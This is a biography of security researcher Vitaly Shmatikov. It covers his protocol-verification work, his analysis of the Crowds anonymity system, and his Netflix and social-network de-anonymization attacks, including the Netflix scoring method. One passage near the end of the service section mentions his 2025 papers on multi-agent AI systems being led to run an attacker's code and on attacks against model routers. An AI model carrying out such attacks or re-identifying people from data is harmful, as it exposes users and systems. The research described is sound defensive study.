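# Vitaly Shmatikov: a professional biography

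## Posts, awards and present role

Vitaly Shmatikov is a computer security researcher and a professor of computer science at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's campus in New York City. Most of his papers either find new ways to attack computer systems or look for ways to prevent attacks. He started with security protocols, the fixed exchanges of messages that let two computers agree on a secret or sign a contract even if one side cheats. Later he moved to the privacy of published data. In his best-known paper, from 2008, he and Arvind Narayanan put names back on film ratings that Netflix had released without them. Much of his work since about 2015 is about what outsiders can learn about the data behind a trained machine learning model and how they can tamper with the model itself.

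### From Moscow to New York

Shmatikov grew up in Moscow and studied as an undergraduate at Moscow University and the University of Washington, according to the hiring notice that Staci R. Norman posted for the computer science department of the University of Texas at Austin. The notice includes no dates for these studies and does not specify which university awarded his first degree. He then earned two graduate degrees from Stanford, a master's in engineering-economic systems, which applies mathematical modeling to business and policy decisions, and a PhD in computer science. Norman adds that he is a keen skier and a private pilot with an instrument rating, which qualifies him to fly in cloud.

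Shmatikov's doctorate dates from 2000. The bibliography dblp lists his thesis, *Finite-State Analysis of Security Protocols*, under that year on its page *Vitaly Shmatikov*. Neurotree, an academic family tree that its users edit, lists John Mitchell as his adviser on its page *Vitaly Shmatikov, Ph.D*. This is John C. Mitchell, who works on both programming languages and security. Shmatikov's early papers cover both fields. In 1999 he published on protocols and co-wrote two papers on the theory of classes and objects in programming languages, one of them with Mitchell.

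He next worked at SRI International, a nonprofit research institute in Menlo Park, California. None of his published biographies gives a starting date, but he was there by 2001, when his paper with Millen, *Constraint Solving for Bounded-Process Cryptographic Protocol Analysis*, listed SRI's Computer Science Laboratory as their address. Norman says he built tools and formal methods for checking secure systems automatically and did some work on anonymity and privacy. The USENIX association still lists him under "SRI". Its 2004 security symposium accepted his paper on how organizations can pool their security alerts without exposing their own networks.

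He joined the University of Texas at Austin as an assistant professor in the fall of 2004. His 2014 speaker biography for SecureComm, a conference on the security of communication networks, lists him as an associate professor at Texas and a visiting scholar at Cornell NYC Tech, as Cornell's New York campus was then called. The biography does not date the promotion or the start of the visit, so he may already have been a visiting scholar for some time.

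The permanent move became public in early 2016, when Biometric Update's *Cornell Tech adds four of the world’s leading cybersecurity experts to faculty* reported his appointment as professor, along with those of Ari Juels, Rafael Pass and Thomas Ristenpart. The article does not give his start date.

Shmatikov, then a new recruit, explained Cornell Tech's appeal in The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cyber Security Experts Join Cornell Tech Faculty* (2016). He saw "a unique opportunity to create a new type of university", and thought nothing like it had happened in America for at least a century. Cornell Tech was still unfinished, and Ristenpart called it a startup in the same article. Shmatikov also said he enjoys finding research approaches that show a security or privacy problem "in a new light". For him, this includes finding new types of vulnerability and better explaining what security and privacy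 should mean as threats change.

### Threat models and published attacks

In *Meet Cornell's Cybersecurity Troublemaker*, a short notice from the Association of American Universities, Shmatikov says a security researcher is "sort of paid to be a troublemaker" and to do "things that other people don't want to do and don't want to think ...". He thinks this suits a certain type of personality very well.

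The troublemaking follows a method that starts from a threat model, a statement of what an attacker knows, can do and wants. For example, whether the front door of a rented apartment is secure depends on who is trying to get in. A decent lock will stop a passing thief who knows nothing about the place, can try the handle or force a cheap lock, and wants a laptop fast. The same lock won't stop a former tenant who kept a key. A thicker door wouldn't help either, so the landlord has to change the lock.

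A lot of Shmatikov's work consists of finding attackers whom a system's designers overlooked. Removing names from a set of film ratings protects subscribers from an attacker who knows nothing else about them, but it does much less against one who has already seen a few of a subscriber's ratings elsewhere. Researchers call such outside knowledge auxiliary information. In *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, a look back at their Netflix work, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) argued that designers of privacy systems often underestimate its power.

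The essay also helps explain why researchers in this field publish attacks. One working attack refutes a claim that a system is safe, but failed attempts don't prove it, because the next attacker may be cleverer or know more. As the two put it, "Attacks only get better with time". Privacy advocates usually have to show that somebody can link the data to individuals. The two conclude that whoever holds the data should instead have to show that nobody can, and that the privacy of a database should rest on a provable guarantee.

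They give a second reason, which concerns the public more than engineers. Users feel safe when a company tells them their data is anonymous, whether or not the anonymization works. Most people immediately understand a demonstration that puts a name to a record.

Narayanan and Shmatikov use Apple's differential privacy as an example of a promise that no longer matches its substance. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, where the designer picks the number ε. Scholars typically accept an ε of about 1, which makes the factor about 2.7. Outside researchers who examined Apple's software found an ε of 16 per day, which makes the factor almost 9 million. Narayanan and Shmatikov called the resulting risk over a million times worse than what scholars recommend, and the ratio e^16/e^1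 is about 3.3 million. Apple's factor is an upper limit on what could leak, not a measurement of what did, so it does not prove that Apple exposed anybody, but a limit that high guarantees almost no privacy.

An obvious objection to publishing an attack is that it shows others how to carry it out. For software, a reasonable answer is that the researcher can warn the maker first, and the maker can repair the flaw. Shmatikov's talk at SecureComm followed roughly this pattern. He first showed that many programs failed to check whom they were connecting to over supposedly secure links, then presented an automatic way of finding such bugs. The answer is weaker for data, because nobody can recall a data set once strangers have copied it. An attack on a data set therefore helps future subscribers more than the people already in it.

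According to the SecureComm biography, his research group has discovered more than 200 high-impact vulnerabilities, and reports by the US Federal Trade Commission and Federal Communications Commission have cited the group's work. The biography does not list the vulnerabilities, and "high-impact" is its own term.

### Awards

Computer scientists publish their main results more at conferences than in journals, and the conferences give the awards. Some awards go to new papers, chosen by judges who cannot yet know how influential the papers will be. Test-of-time awards recognize the influence of papers at least ten years old.

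The Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium (PETS) keeps the record of the PET Award for privacy research. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (2019) announced the first test-of-time award listed for him in the table below. The symposium lists its paper prizes on its *Awards* page for 2012 and in *Best Paper Awards 2013* (2013) and *Best Paper Awards 2014* (2014). The two latest honors come from the Symposium on Logic in Computer Science (LICS) and the Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS). ACM SIGSAC's *ACM CCS The Test-of-Time Award* lists the CCS winners.

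| Year | Award | Paper and co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | PET Award | *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets*, with Arvind Narayanan |
| 2012 | IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Best Student Paper | *Memento: Learning Secrets from Process Footprints*, with Suman Jana |
| 2013 | PET Award, runner-up | *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Machine*, with Alan Dunn, Emmett Witchel and five others |
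| 2013 | IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Best Practical Paper | *The Parrot is Dead: Observing Unobservable Network Communications*, with Amir Houmansadr and Chad Brubaker |
| 2014 | PET Award | *A Scanner Darkly: Protecting User Privacy from Perceptual Applications*, with Suman Jana and Arvind Narayanan |
| 2014 | IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Best Practical Paper | *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation...*, with Chad Brubaker, Suman Jana, Baishakhi Ray and Sarfraz Khurshid |
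| 2018 | PET Award (one of two winning papers) | *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, with Reza Shokri, Marco Stronati and Congzheng Song |
| 2019 | IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Test of Time | *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets*, with Arvind Narayanan |
| 2023 | LICS Test-of-Time | *Intruder Deductions, Constraint Solving and Insecurity Decision in Presence of Exclusive or*, with Hubert Comon-Lundh |
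| 2025 | CCS Test-of-Time | *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning*, with Reza Shokri |

The awards in the last three rows are probably the most notable, because each honors a different part of Shmatikov's career. The LICS paper, from 2003, is part of his work on protocols. The jury credited it and a paper by a French and German team with important progress on checking protocols automatically, and cited the mature tools that now do this. The 2019 award went to the Netflix paper, which had already won the PET Award in the year it appeared. The 2025 award went to a 2015 paper on training a model jointly without pooling the data. Google also funded research on that subject. Adam Smith's CV at Boston University lists a Google faculty research award for "Privacy-preserving Deep Learning" from 2016 to 2018, with Shmatikov as principal investigator.

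Three more prizes are documented only in biographies of Shmatikov. SecureComm's biography lists a Test-of-Time Award from CCS in 2011, and Biometric Update's lists it without the year, but neither names the paper. ACM SIGSAC's list of winners starts in 2012. Every winning paper on it was ten years old, so a 2011 award would suggest a paper from the 2001 conference. SecureComm's biography also lists a 2012 prize for applied security papers from NYU-Poly and AT&T, and a best student paper prize at the 2013 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium. He had two papers at that symposium, and the biography does not identify which one won.

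### Service, students and the present

Dblp lists Shmatikov as co-editor of the CCS proceedings for 2010, with Ehab Al-Shaer and Angelos Keromytis, and for 2011, with Yan Chen and George Danezis. Editors of such volumes are normally the conference's chairs, who run the reviewing and so have considerable influence over what the field reads, though dblp does not record whether he held that office. In 2008 he was the sole editor of the proceedings of a smaller workshop on formal methods in security.

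He chaired the PET Award in 2009, the year after he won it, and sat on its committee in 2011, 2012 and from 2015 to 2017. He was not chair or a committee member in any year when he won, but Narayanan was on the 2014 committee, which gave the prize to a paper Narayanan had written with Shmatikov and Jana. PETS does not record how the committee handled this.

Neurotree lists Narayanan, who finished in 2009, and Jana, at Texas, as Shmatikov's doctoral students. Anyone can edit that site, so it is weak evidence alone, but the publications are consistent with the listing. Narayanan first appears as a co-author with Shmatikov in 2005 and Jana in 2011, and one or both of them co-wrote five of the nine papers in the table.

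His current students are harder to identify. Collin Zhang, Tingwei Zhang and Rishi Jha recur as co-authors on his papers from 2024 and early 2025, but dblp does not distinguish students from colleagues, and Neurotree has no entries for his Cornell years. Cornell University's *Security and Privacy Concepts in the Wild* (2021) lists him as the course's instructor for fall 2021. Jialing Pei, one of his two teaching assistants, wrote a paper with him that year on leaks from encrypted databases.

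In early 2025 he was working on the security of systems that combine several language models. He posted a paper with Harold Triedman and Jha on how groups of cooperating AI agents can end up running an attacker's code. Another paper, with Avital Shafran, Roei Schuster and Ristenpart, deals with attacks on routers, the programs that decide which model should answer a query. Ristenpart, who joined the Cornell Tech faculty in the same round of appointments, has been at the University of Toronto since January 2026, on leave from Cornell, and is taking new students only in Toronto.

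## Checking security protocols by computer: Stanford and SRI

Many security protocols have only three or four messages, yet careful readers have missed some mistakes in them for years. The written protocol describes only a single run in which everyone follows the rules. In practice, people run a protocol many times, often with several partners at once, and an attacker can carry a message from one run into another.

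### A flaw in three messages

The standard example is a protocol by Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder, which should convince Alice and Bob that each is really talking to the other. Both have a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to them, and a private key, which only the owner holds and which decrypts those messages. They also use nonces, random numbers made up for a single run. Once they know each other's public keys, three messages remain:

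1. Alice makes up a nonce, Na, and sends it to Bob with her name, encrypted with Bob's public key.
2. Bob decrypts the message, makes up his own nonce, Nb, and sends both nonces back, encrypted with Alice's public key.
3. Alice returns Nb to Bob, encrypted with his public key.

Only Bob could have read Na, so getting it back should prove to Alice that Bob is there. Likewise, getting Nb back should prove to Bob that Alice is there. Paulson (2022) points out in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* that the two could then use the nonces to compute a key for a private conversation.

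The protocol stood for 17 years, and somebody even published a proof that it was correct. Paulson credits the discovery of the flaw to Gavin Lowe, in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, a 1996 paper that also showed how a computer could find it. The attack needs a dishonest user, here called Mallory, with whom Alice chooses to start a session:

1. Alice sends Mallory Na and her name, encrypted with Mallory's key.
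2. Mallory decrypts this, encrypts it again with Bob's key and sends it to Bob, posing as Alice.
3. Bob replies with Na and Nb, encrypted with Alice's key. Mallory cannot read the reply and passes it on to Alice unchanged.
4. Alice takes it for Mallory's answer, decrypts it and returns Nb, encrypted with Mallory's key.
5. Mallory now knows Nb and sends it to Bob, encrypted with Bob's key.

Bob believes he is talking to Alice, who never contacted him. Mallory didn't have to break any encryption, because Alice decrypted Bob's reply. Lowe's repair adds one field, Bob's name, to that encrypted reply. Alice expects Mallory's name there, so she rejects the message.

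Whether this counts as a flaw depends on the threat model. Shmatikov later pointed out in his course slides at UT Austin that the attack works only if Alice willingly talks to the attacker. Needham and Schroeder had assumed that every workstation was well behaved, and their protocol is correct under that assumption.

### Searching every state

Lowe used FDR, a model checker. At Stanford, John Mitchell and Ulrich Stern had applied another model checker, Murphi, to Needham–Schroeder and other small protocols. Engineers originally developed Murphi to check hardware designs. Shmatikov's thesis, *Finite-State Analysis of Security Protocols*, is part of this work, and he explained the method in papers he wrote with Mitchell and Stern.

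The analyst first writes the protocol as variables and rules. The variables record the state of the system, including what each participant is waiting for and which messages are on the network. Each rule pairs a condition with an action. For example, if Bob is waiting for a first message and one has arrived, he sends the reply. The analyst then adds an attacker who controls the network. The attacker can read, store and block any message, and send anything he can assemble from the pieces he knows, but he can decrypt only with the right key. Researchers call him the Dolev–Yao attacker, after Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao. To model a dishonest participant, the analyst gives the attacker that participant's keys.

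The analyst then writes the property as a condition that must hold in every reachable state. For Needham–Schroeder, the condition could be that Bob never finishes a run with Alice unless Alice started one with Bob. The program begins at the initial state, tries every rule that applies, and does the same from each new state. If it reaches a state that violates the condition, it prints the attack as the sequence of steps that led there.

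Mitchell, Shmatikov and Stern (1998), in *Finite-State Analysis of SSL 3.0*, applied this to a much larger protocol, the one browsers and web servers used to set up secure connections. They could not tell from the draft specification what some parts of the messages were for. So they began with a bare, insecure exchange, let Murphi find an attack, added the piece of SSL that stopped it, and repeated this until it found no new attacks. This gave them a reason for each field in the messages.

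Three anomalies remained at the end. In one, an attacker could push a client and server that both supported version 3.0 back to the weaker version 2.0 when they resumed an earlier session. Mitchell and colleagues did not show that anyone could steal data from a real implementation this way. They weren't sure that all their findings were new, since David Wagner and Bruce Schneier had already warned of possible problems with resumed sessions.

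### Signing a contract with a stranger

Secrecy is fairly easy to express as a condition on states, but fairness is harder. Two people at a table can sign a contract at the same moment, but over a network one has to sign first, and the other can then wait for a better offer. A contract-signing protocol is fair if it ends with either both sides holding a valid contract or neither holding one.

In his lecture slides *Contract-Signing Protocols*, Mitchell (2008) cites a proof that strong fairness is impossible without a trusted third party. Sending every contract through that party would create a bottleneck, so "optimistic" protocols involve it only when something goes wrong.

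In *Analysis of a Fair Exchange Protocol* (2000), Shmatikov and Mitchell examined an optimistic protocol by Asokan, Shoup and Waidner. Alice signs the contract text together with a hash of a secret random number, a kind of fingerprint that commits her to the number without revealing it. Bob signs her message together with a hash of his own secret number. Alice then reveals her number, and Bob reveals his. The two signed messages and the two numbers form the contract. If Bob does not respond, Alice can ask a third party to abort. Anyone who holds both signed messages can ask the third party for a replacement contract. The first request to arrive permanently determines the outcome.

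Murphi found no unfairness in a single run between honest parties. With two runs, it found that an attacker who had recorded Alice's old messages could replay them to Bob, and Bob would commit himself to the old text again. Shmatikov and Mitchell give the example of a retailer who keeps ordering the same supplies under identical contracts. The attacker can place an extra order in the retailer's name, and the supplier would have false proof that the retailer placed it.

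In a subtler attack, a dishonest Bob prepares two replies with different secret numbers, sends Alice one and keeps the other. When Alice reveals her number, he combines it with the reply he kept to get a valid contract, then stops responding. Alice gets a replacement contract from the third party, but it is based on the reply he sent her. The two contracts have the same text and are both valid, but they don't match, and the designers had not specified what should happen in that case.

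Both attacks work because nothing ties Alice's number to the reply she is answering. In the repaired protocol, she signs the number together with the hash from Bob's reply, and Bob does the same in his last message. A replayed number and the reply that Bob kept back then both carry the wrong hash.

These weaknesses are real but modest. Shmatikov and Mitchell admitted that the designers may never have meant to prevent replays, and a date in the contract would expose one. They also artificially limited the attacker to two requests to the third party per run, since otherwise the third party's records, and with them the number of states, could grow forever.

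A fair protocol can still give one side leverage. Suppose Bob has committed to buying Alice's car while she can still back out. If she can prove this to Carol, she can use it to push up Carol's offer. Garay, Jakobsson and MacKenzie, in *Abuse-Free Optimistic Contract Signing*, called a protocol abuse-free if nobody can prove to an outsider that they can still back out while the other side is committed. Their protocol starts with private signatures. These convince only the recipient, but the third party can convert them into ordinary signatures.

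In *Analysis of Abuse-Free Contract Signing* (2001), Shmatikov and Mitchell found a problem with the third party in this protocol. Suppose Alice starts a contract and then aborts it. Bob, not knowing this, asks the third party to complete the deal and has to include his ordinary signature. The third party refuses, but it now holds that signature. If it leaks the signature to Alice, she has Bob's signature on the contract and Bob has only a notice of cancellation. As they emphasize in their journal article *Finite-state analysis of two contract signing protocols* (2002), Bob also can't prove that the third party was at fault. In the repaired version, Bob sends the third party a private signature instead. The third party would have to convert this signature before Alice could use it, and Bob could hold the third party accountable for the conversion.

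In 2003 Shmatikov, Mitchell, Rohit Chadha and Andre Scedrov concluded that no better protocol could remove the leverage itself. Mitchell's slides sketch the argument. Suppose a protocol is fair and neither side can make the other wait forever, and Alice is willing to wait a little before calling the third party. At some point, a message from her lets Bob get the contract from the third party without her help. Just before that message, Bob must have been able to abort, because otherwise he could have been left waiting forever. The third party has not heard from Alice, so Bob can still abort after the message arrives. He can now choose either outcome, and a protocol can at most stop him from proving that he has this choice.

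Whether a party has a choice depends on the strategies available to it, which a search for bad states doesn't capture well. Kremer and Raskin (2002) therefore modeled contract-signing protocols as games in *Game Analysis of Abuse-Free Contract Signing* and checked what strategies the players had.

### From finite search to constraints

A finite search that finds no attack proves only that the small model has none. Mitchell and colleagues could analyze four or five participants and five to seven protocol steps in minutes, but doubling or tripling those numbers could take many hours or use up the computer's memory. For the repaired Needham–Schroeder protocol, Lowe proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply one on the small system he had checked. A finite search also needs a fixed message format, so it can miss attacks that use messages in a different format.

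No program can remove every limit, because the problem is undecidable when the number of runs is unlimited. At SRI, Millen and Shmatikov kept the limit on runs but dropped the limit on message size. Other researchers had already proved that the problem is decidable for a finite number of runs. Millen and Shmatikov contributed a simple, practical procedure that also handles keys built from other data, as in SSL.

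Their procedure leaves the unknown parts of messages as variables instead of listing every possible message. It takes a fixed set of protocol runs and puts their messages in some order. Each message that an honest participant receives becomes a constraint that the attacker must be able to build it from what he has seen so far. The procedure then uses rules to break the constraints into simpler ones. To build a pair, the attacker must build both halves, and to build an encrypted message, he can build its contents and the key. He can also reuse a message he has seen if filling in some variables makes it match the one he needs. When only variables are left to build, an attack exists, because the attacker can fill them with anything he knows. If every way of applying the rules fails for every order of messages, there is no attack on that set of runs, no matter how long or unusual the attacker's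 messages are.

The program took less than three pages of Prolog, a programming language suited to this kind of search, and often ran in a fraction of a second. Millen and Shmatikov tried it on Lowe's repaired protocol with Alice's name moved before her nonce in the first message. This small change allowed an attack. Posing as Alice, Mallory sends Bob a first message with the name "Mallory" where the nonce should be. Bob's reply to Alice then contains "Mallory", followed by Nb and "Bob". Mallory forwards it to Alice as if it were the first message of a new run. Alice reads "Mallory" as the sender's name and the rest as one long nonce, which she returns encrypted with Mallory's key.

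This works only if Alice's software can mistake a name and a nonce for a single longer nonce, which Millen and Shmatikov called somewhat implausible but not impossible. Constraint solving has since become a textbook method. The tutorial *Formal Models and Techniques for Analyzing Security Protocols* (2017) teaches it for protocols with a bounded number of runs. Kähler and Küsters extended it to the strategic properties of contract signing in *A Constraint-Based Algorithm for Contract-Signing Protocols*.

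### When the cryptography is not a black box

The 2001 procedure treated encryption as a black box and ignored its algebraic properties. This is unrealistic for some operations, such as exclusive-or, which combines two strings of bits. Applying the same string twice cancels it out, so an attacker who sees a key combined with a known message can recover the key without decrypting anything. Comon-Lundh and Shmatikov (2003), in *Intruder Deductions, Constraint Solving and Insecurity Decision in Presence of Exclusive or*, gave the attacker this ability and proved that a computer can still decide whether an attack exists.

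Diffie–Hellman key exchange poses a similar problem. Alice sends g^a, Bob sends g^b, and each raises what they receive to their own secret power. They get the same key because (g^a)^b equals (g^b)^a. A program without this rule treats the two results as different keys, so it cannot follow even an honest run. In *Symbolic Protocol Analysis With an Abelian Group Operator or Diffie-Hellman Exponentiation*, Millen and Shmatikov reduced the search for attacks to a solvable set of quadratic equations in whole numbers. In a 2004 paper, Shmatikov reduced the search to linear equations and allowed exponentiation from any base, not just a fixed g.

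A broader objection is that all these models assume the attacker either has a key or learns nothing. Real attackers can guess, gather statistics or recover part of a secret, and Mitchell and colleagues listed these omissions in 1998. A protocol could pass every symbolic check and still fail because its encryption leaks information.

The answer is to prove that, with strong enough cryptography, a symbolic proof also holds against realistic attackers. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) built an idealized cryptographic library that an analyst can use much like the Dolev–Yao model, along with a real implementation that is provably secure under active attack. They used it to prove that Lowe's repaired protocol is secure if implemented with standard, provably secure encryption. Shmatikov worked on the same problem. dblp lists a 2005 paper with Prateek Gupta on computationally sound analysis of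 key exchange, and another from that year with Mitchell, Anupam Datta, Ante Derek and Mathieu Turuani that defines the meaning of a protocol logic in terms of probability and limited computing power.

This resolves the objection for protocols and cryptography that satisfy the assumptions of such proofs. It doesn't cover programming mistakes, which Shmatikov later looked for in SSL software.

### How well does a crowd hide its members?

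Some systems rely on chance, so how likely an attack is to succeed matters more than whether it is possible. One is Crowds, which Michael Reiter and Aviel Rubin designed to hide who is visiting a website. A user's request first goes to a randomly chosen member of the crowd. That member flips a weighted coin to decide whether to deliver it to the website or pass it to another random member, who does the same. Whoever receives a request can't tell whether the previous member wrote it or forwarded it.

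In *Probabilistic Model Checking of an Anonymity System*, the 2004 version of a 2002 conference paper, Shmatikov modeled Crowds as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. He used the model checker PRISM to calculate how often dishonest members who pool their observations would identify a user. Reiter and Rubin had proved that, in a large enough crowd, a dishonest member on the path has at most a 50% chance of seeing the real sender directly before him.

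Their guarantee covers a single path, but members must build new paths whenever the crowd's membership changes. Shmatikov assumed that the attacker can tell when two paths belong to the same unknown user, perhaps from a cookie. The real sender starts all of these paths, so the attacker tends to see the sender more often than anyone else. With five honest members and one dishonest one, the chance of seeing the sender at least twice rises from 13.8% after three paths to 42.7% after six.

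Reiter and Rubin had foreseen this danger, and others analyzed it independently of Shmatikov. Wright, Adler and colleagues proved in *The Predecessor Attack* that it also affects onion routing and several other anonymity systems.

His second finding, which was new and surprising, was that a repeated appearance is stronger evidence against a member of a larger crowd. Suppose the attacker has seen the real sender at least twice in six paths. The chance that nobody else has also appeared twice is 86.9% in the crowd of six, and 96.1% in a crowd with the same proportion of dishonest members, 20 honest and four dishonest. This is because an innocent member of a big crowd rarely appears on two paths by accident.

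Shmatikov interpreted this as a loss of anonymity, since the chance of detection fell "only slightly" as the crowd grew. His own figures suggest a milder conclusion, that a larger crowd still protects its members better, but those it fails to protect find it harder to deny being the sender. After six paths, the chance of seeing the sender at least twice drops from 42.7% in the small crowd to 30.5% in the large one. Multiplying these by the figures above shows that the chance that the sender is the only person seen twice falls from about 37% to 29%.

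The attacker in this study links separate observations of one person without breaking encryption or forging messages. Shmatikov soon showed how much the same approach could reveal in published data.

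## Data privacy and software security at Texas

In October 2006, two years after Shmatikov arrived in Austin, the DVD rental company Netflix announced a million-dollar prize for improving its film recommendations. It gave contestants 100,480,507 ratings that 480,189 subscribers had given to 17,770 films between December 1999 and December 2005. Each rating was from one to five stars and had a date. Netflix replaced the subscribers' names with random numbers.

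Netflix reassured subscribers in its FAQ that even someone who knew all their own ratings and dates probably couldn't find themselves reliably in the data, because the company had released less than a tenth of its data and had altered some of that. Shmatikov and his doctoral student Arvind Narayanan disagreed in *How To Break Anonymity of the Netflix Prize Dataset*, which they first posted that same month and presented in a later version at a 2008 conference. They asked acquaintances for their rating histories and found two of them in the published data. Netflix had altered at most 1 of 306 ratings for one and 5 of 229 for the other.

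### Finding one subscriber among 480,189

The attacker in their threat model wants one person's complete record and starts with a little auxiliary information, perhaps from a chat with a colleague. He knows a few films she rated, and roughly how much she liked them and when she rated them. Some of this may be wrong, and he doesn't know whether Netflix published her record.

He first gives every record a score:

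Score(aux, r) = Σ wt(i) × Sim(aux_i, r_i), where wt(i) = 1 / log n_i

Here aux is what the attacker knows, r is a record, and the sum runs over the films he knows about. In the simplest version, Sim is 1 if the record's rating and date for film i are close to what he believes, and 0 otherwise. The term n_i is the number of subscribers who rated film i, so a match on an obscure film adds more to the score than a match on a popular one.

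The attacker then subtracts the second-best score from the best and divides the difference by the standard deviation of all the scores. Narayanan and Shmatikov call the result the eccentricity. If it is below 1.5, he concludes that he has no match.

The example below uses invented ratings and base-10 logarithms, and counts a film as a match if its rating is within one star and its date within 14 days.

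| Film | Subscribers who rated it | Weight | Attacker's belief | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockbuster | 100,000 | 0.20 | 4 stars, March 1 | 4 stars, March 3 | 4 stars, March 9 |
| Thriller | 1,000 | 0.33 | 5 stars, March 14 | 5 stars, March 15 | 4 stars, March 20 |
| Documentary | 100 | 0.50 | 2 stars, April 5 | 1 star, April 2 | Not rated |
| Score | | | | 1.03 | 0.53 |

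Suppose these are the two best scores and the standard deviation of all scores is 0.1. The eccentricity is then 0.50 / 0.1 = 5, and the attacker accepts record A. If he hadn't known about the documentary, both records would have scored 0.53 and he would have had to give up. In the real experiments, the score changed gradually with the difference in stars and days rather than depending on a yes-or-no test.

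A simple calculation shows why a few ratings can identify a subscriber. Suppose a wrong record has less than a one-in-two chance of matching each fact the attacker knows. The chance that it matches all m facts is below (1/2)^m, and the chance that at least one of N wrong records matches them all is below N × (1/2)^m. For 480,189 records, 26 facts bring this below 1%, and doubling the number of records requires only one more fact. Real subscribers are much easier to tell apart than this calculation assumes, since most have no counterpart in the data whose list of films is even half similar to theirs.

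### What the Netflix experiments showed

An attacker who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings, two of them possibly wrong, and their dates to within two weeks could uniquely identify 99% of the records. Two ratings were enough for 68% if the dates were accurate to within three days. For the other 32%, he needed about 3 more bits of information, equivalent to choosing among roughly eight candidates. Without any dates, he could single out 84% of subscribers if he knew eight films outside the 500 most popular and was right about six of them. This condition was easy to meet, since 80% of subscribers had rated at least ten such films.

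Netflix had published only a sample, so the best match might have been a stranger who happened to resemble the target. To test for this, Narayanan and Shmatikov ran the attack on a randomly chosen record, then deleted that record and ran it again. With enough auxiliary information, the algorithm usually found the record the first time and correctly reported no match the second time.

These percentages apply only if the attacker already has the ratings. To test whether he could get them from a public source, the two used the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people post ratings, often under their own names. Its terms of service restricted automatic collection, so they sampled only a few dozen users. They found apparent matches for two, with eccentricities of about 28 and 15, compared with no more than 2 for nearly all the others.

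The two matches are very strong, but nobody confirmed them with the people concerned or with Netflix. As Narayanan and Shmatikov warned, the test also does not show how many IMDb users an attacker could find in the Netflix data. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anonymity and the Netflix Dataset*, stressed that they had not reversed the anonymity of the whole data set, only that of subscribers in the sample who had also rated films on IMDb under their own names. Even this overstates the result, because they tried only a few dozen IMDb users.

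Narayanan and Shmatikov's interpretation of one man's record is less well supported than the match itself. They inferred his politics from his opinions of *Fahrenheit 9/11* and a film about Noam Chomsky, and wondered whether his dislike of *Super Size Me* implied something about his size, though people dislike documentaries for many reasons. The privacy problem doesn't depend on these guesses, because the man had chosen to publish only some of his ratings and the attack revealed the rest.

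### Recognizing people by their friends

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2009) moved from data about individuals, such as film ratings, to data about the connections between people. In *De-anonymizing Social Networks*, they asked whether an attacker could identify people from the pattern of these connections alone. Social networks were already sharing such patterns, without names, with advertisers and researchers.

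The attacker has two networks, one with names and one without, and some people belong to both. He starts with a few "seeds", people he has already recognized in both networks, perhaps because he knows them, and uses them to find more matches. If five of Ana's contacts in the named network already have matches, and four of those matches are linked to the same nameless account, that account may well be hers. Each candidate's score depends on how many of these matches it is linked to, with a correction so that accounts with thousands of connections don't score highest just because they have so many. As in the Netflix attack, the best candidate must be clearly ahead of the second best. The algorithm also runs the comparison in reverse, and keeps the match only if Ana is the best candidate for the nameless account. Each new match helps find others, and the algorithm revisits earlier matches to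 correct mistakes.

The process spreads widely only above a threshold number of seeds. In a trial on two overlapping pieces of a real network, each with over 100,000 members, it usually died out with about 15 seeds and spread widely with about 45. Narayanan and Shmatikov cautioned that these numbers depend on the network.

For the main experiment, they collected 3.3 million Flickr accounts as the named network and 224,000 Twitter accounts, which they treated as anonymous. To check the results, they matched usernames and real names across the two services and found about 27,000 people who seemed to use both. They drew 150 seeds from this group. The algorithm identified 30.8% of the known users correctly and 12.1% incorrectly, and made no match for the other 57%. These figures give more weight to users with more connections.

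The paper's summary gives this as a 12% error rate. *An Efficient and Robust Social Network De-anonymization Attack* (2016) credits the algorithm as the first to re-identify people in social networks on a large scale and calls the rate relatively low. But the 12.1% is a share of all known users, including those the algorithm didn't match. It matched 42.9% of known users, so about 28% of its matches (12.1 out of 42.9) were wrong. The 28% figure is more relevant to an attacker deciding whether to trust a particular match.

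Some of the mistakes were near misses. In 41% of them, the algorithm picked an account directly connected to the right one, and in 55% it picked someone who reported the same location. The result is still striking because the attack uses no names, photos or messages, and the known users had less than 15% of their relationships in common across the two sites. It is uncertain how well the attack works for everyone else, because people who use the same distinctive name on two sites may be unusual in other ways too.

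### No safe list of fields

Companies and laws often divide data into "personally identifiable information", such as names and phone numbers, and everything else. American health privacy rules, for example, list 18 kinds of identifier that an organization can remove before it releases records. Narayanan and Shmatikov rejected this division in *Myths and Fallacies of "Personally Identifiable Information"*, an essay dblp lists under 2010. They argued that any fact that distinguishes people can help identify them, depending on what else an attacker knows, so no fixed list can separate identifying data from harmless data.

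Their two attacks support this view. One of the two IMDb matches relied mainly on the dates of film ratings, which few people would consider identifiers. Narayanan and Shmatikov acknowledged in 2019 that the underlying idea was old. Researchers had known for at least 60 years that several facts can together identify a person even if none does so alone. Most of the earlier work used demographic facts, because that was what databases contained. Latanya Sweeney, for example, had found the medical record of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, from his sex, date of birth and ZIP code. An organization can make those three fields less precise, but doing the same to hundreds of film ratings would ruin them for research.

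Narayanan called his blog "33 Bits of Entropy", because 33 yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2^33, or about 8.6 billion, people. *33 Bits of Nonsense* (2011), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objected that campaigners were misusing this number to treat virtually all information as personally identifiable. Its criticism of the slogan has some merit, because 33 bits is how much information it takes to single out one person, not how much a given data set contains. A person's sex, for example, provides only about one bit.

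### The case for de-identification

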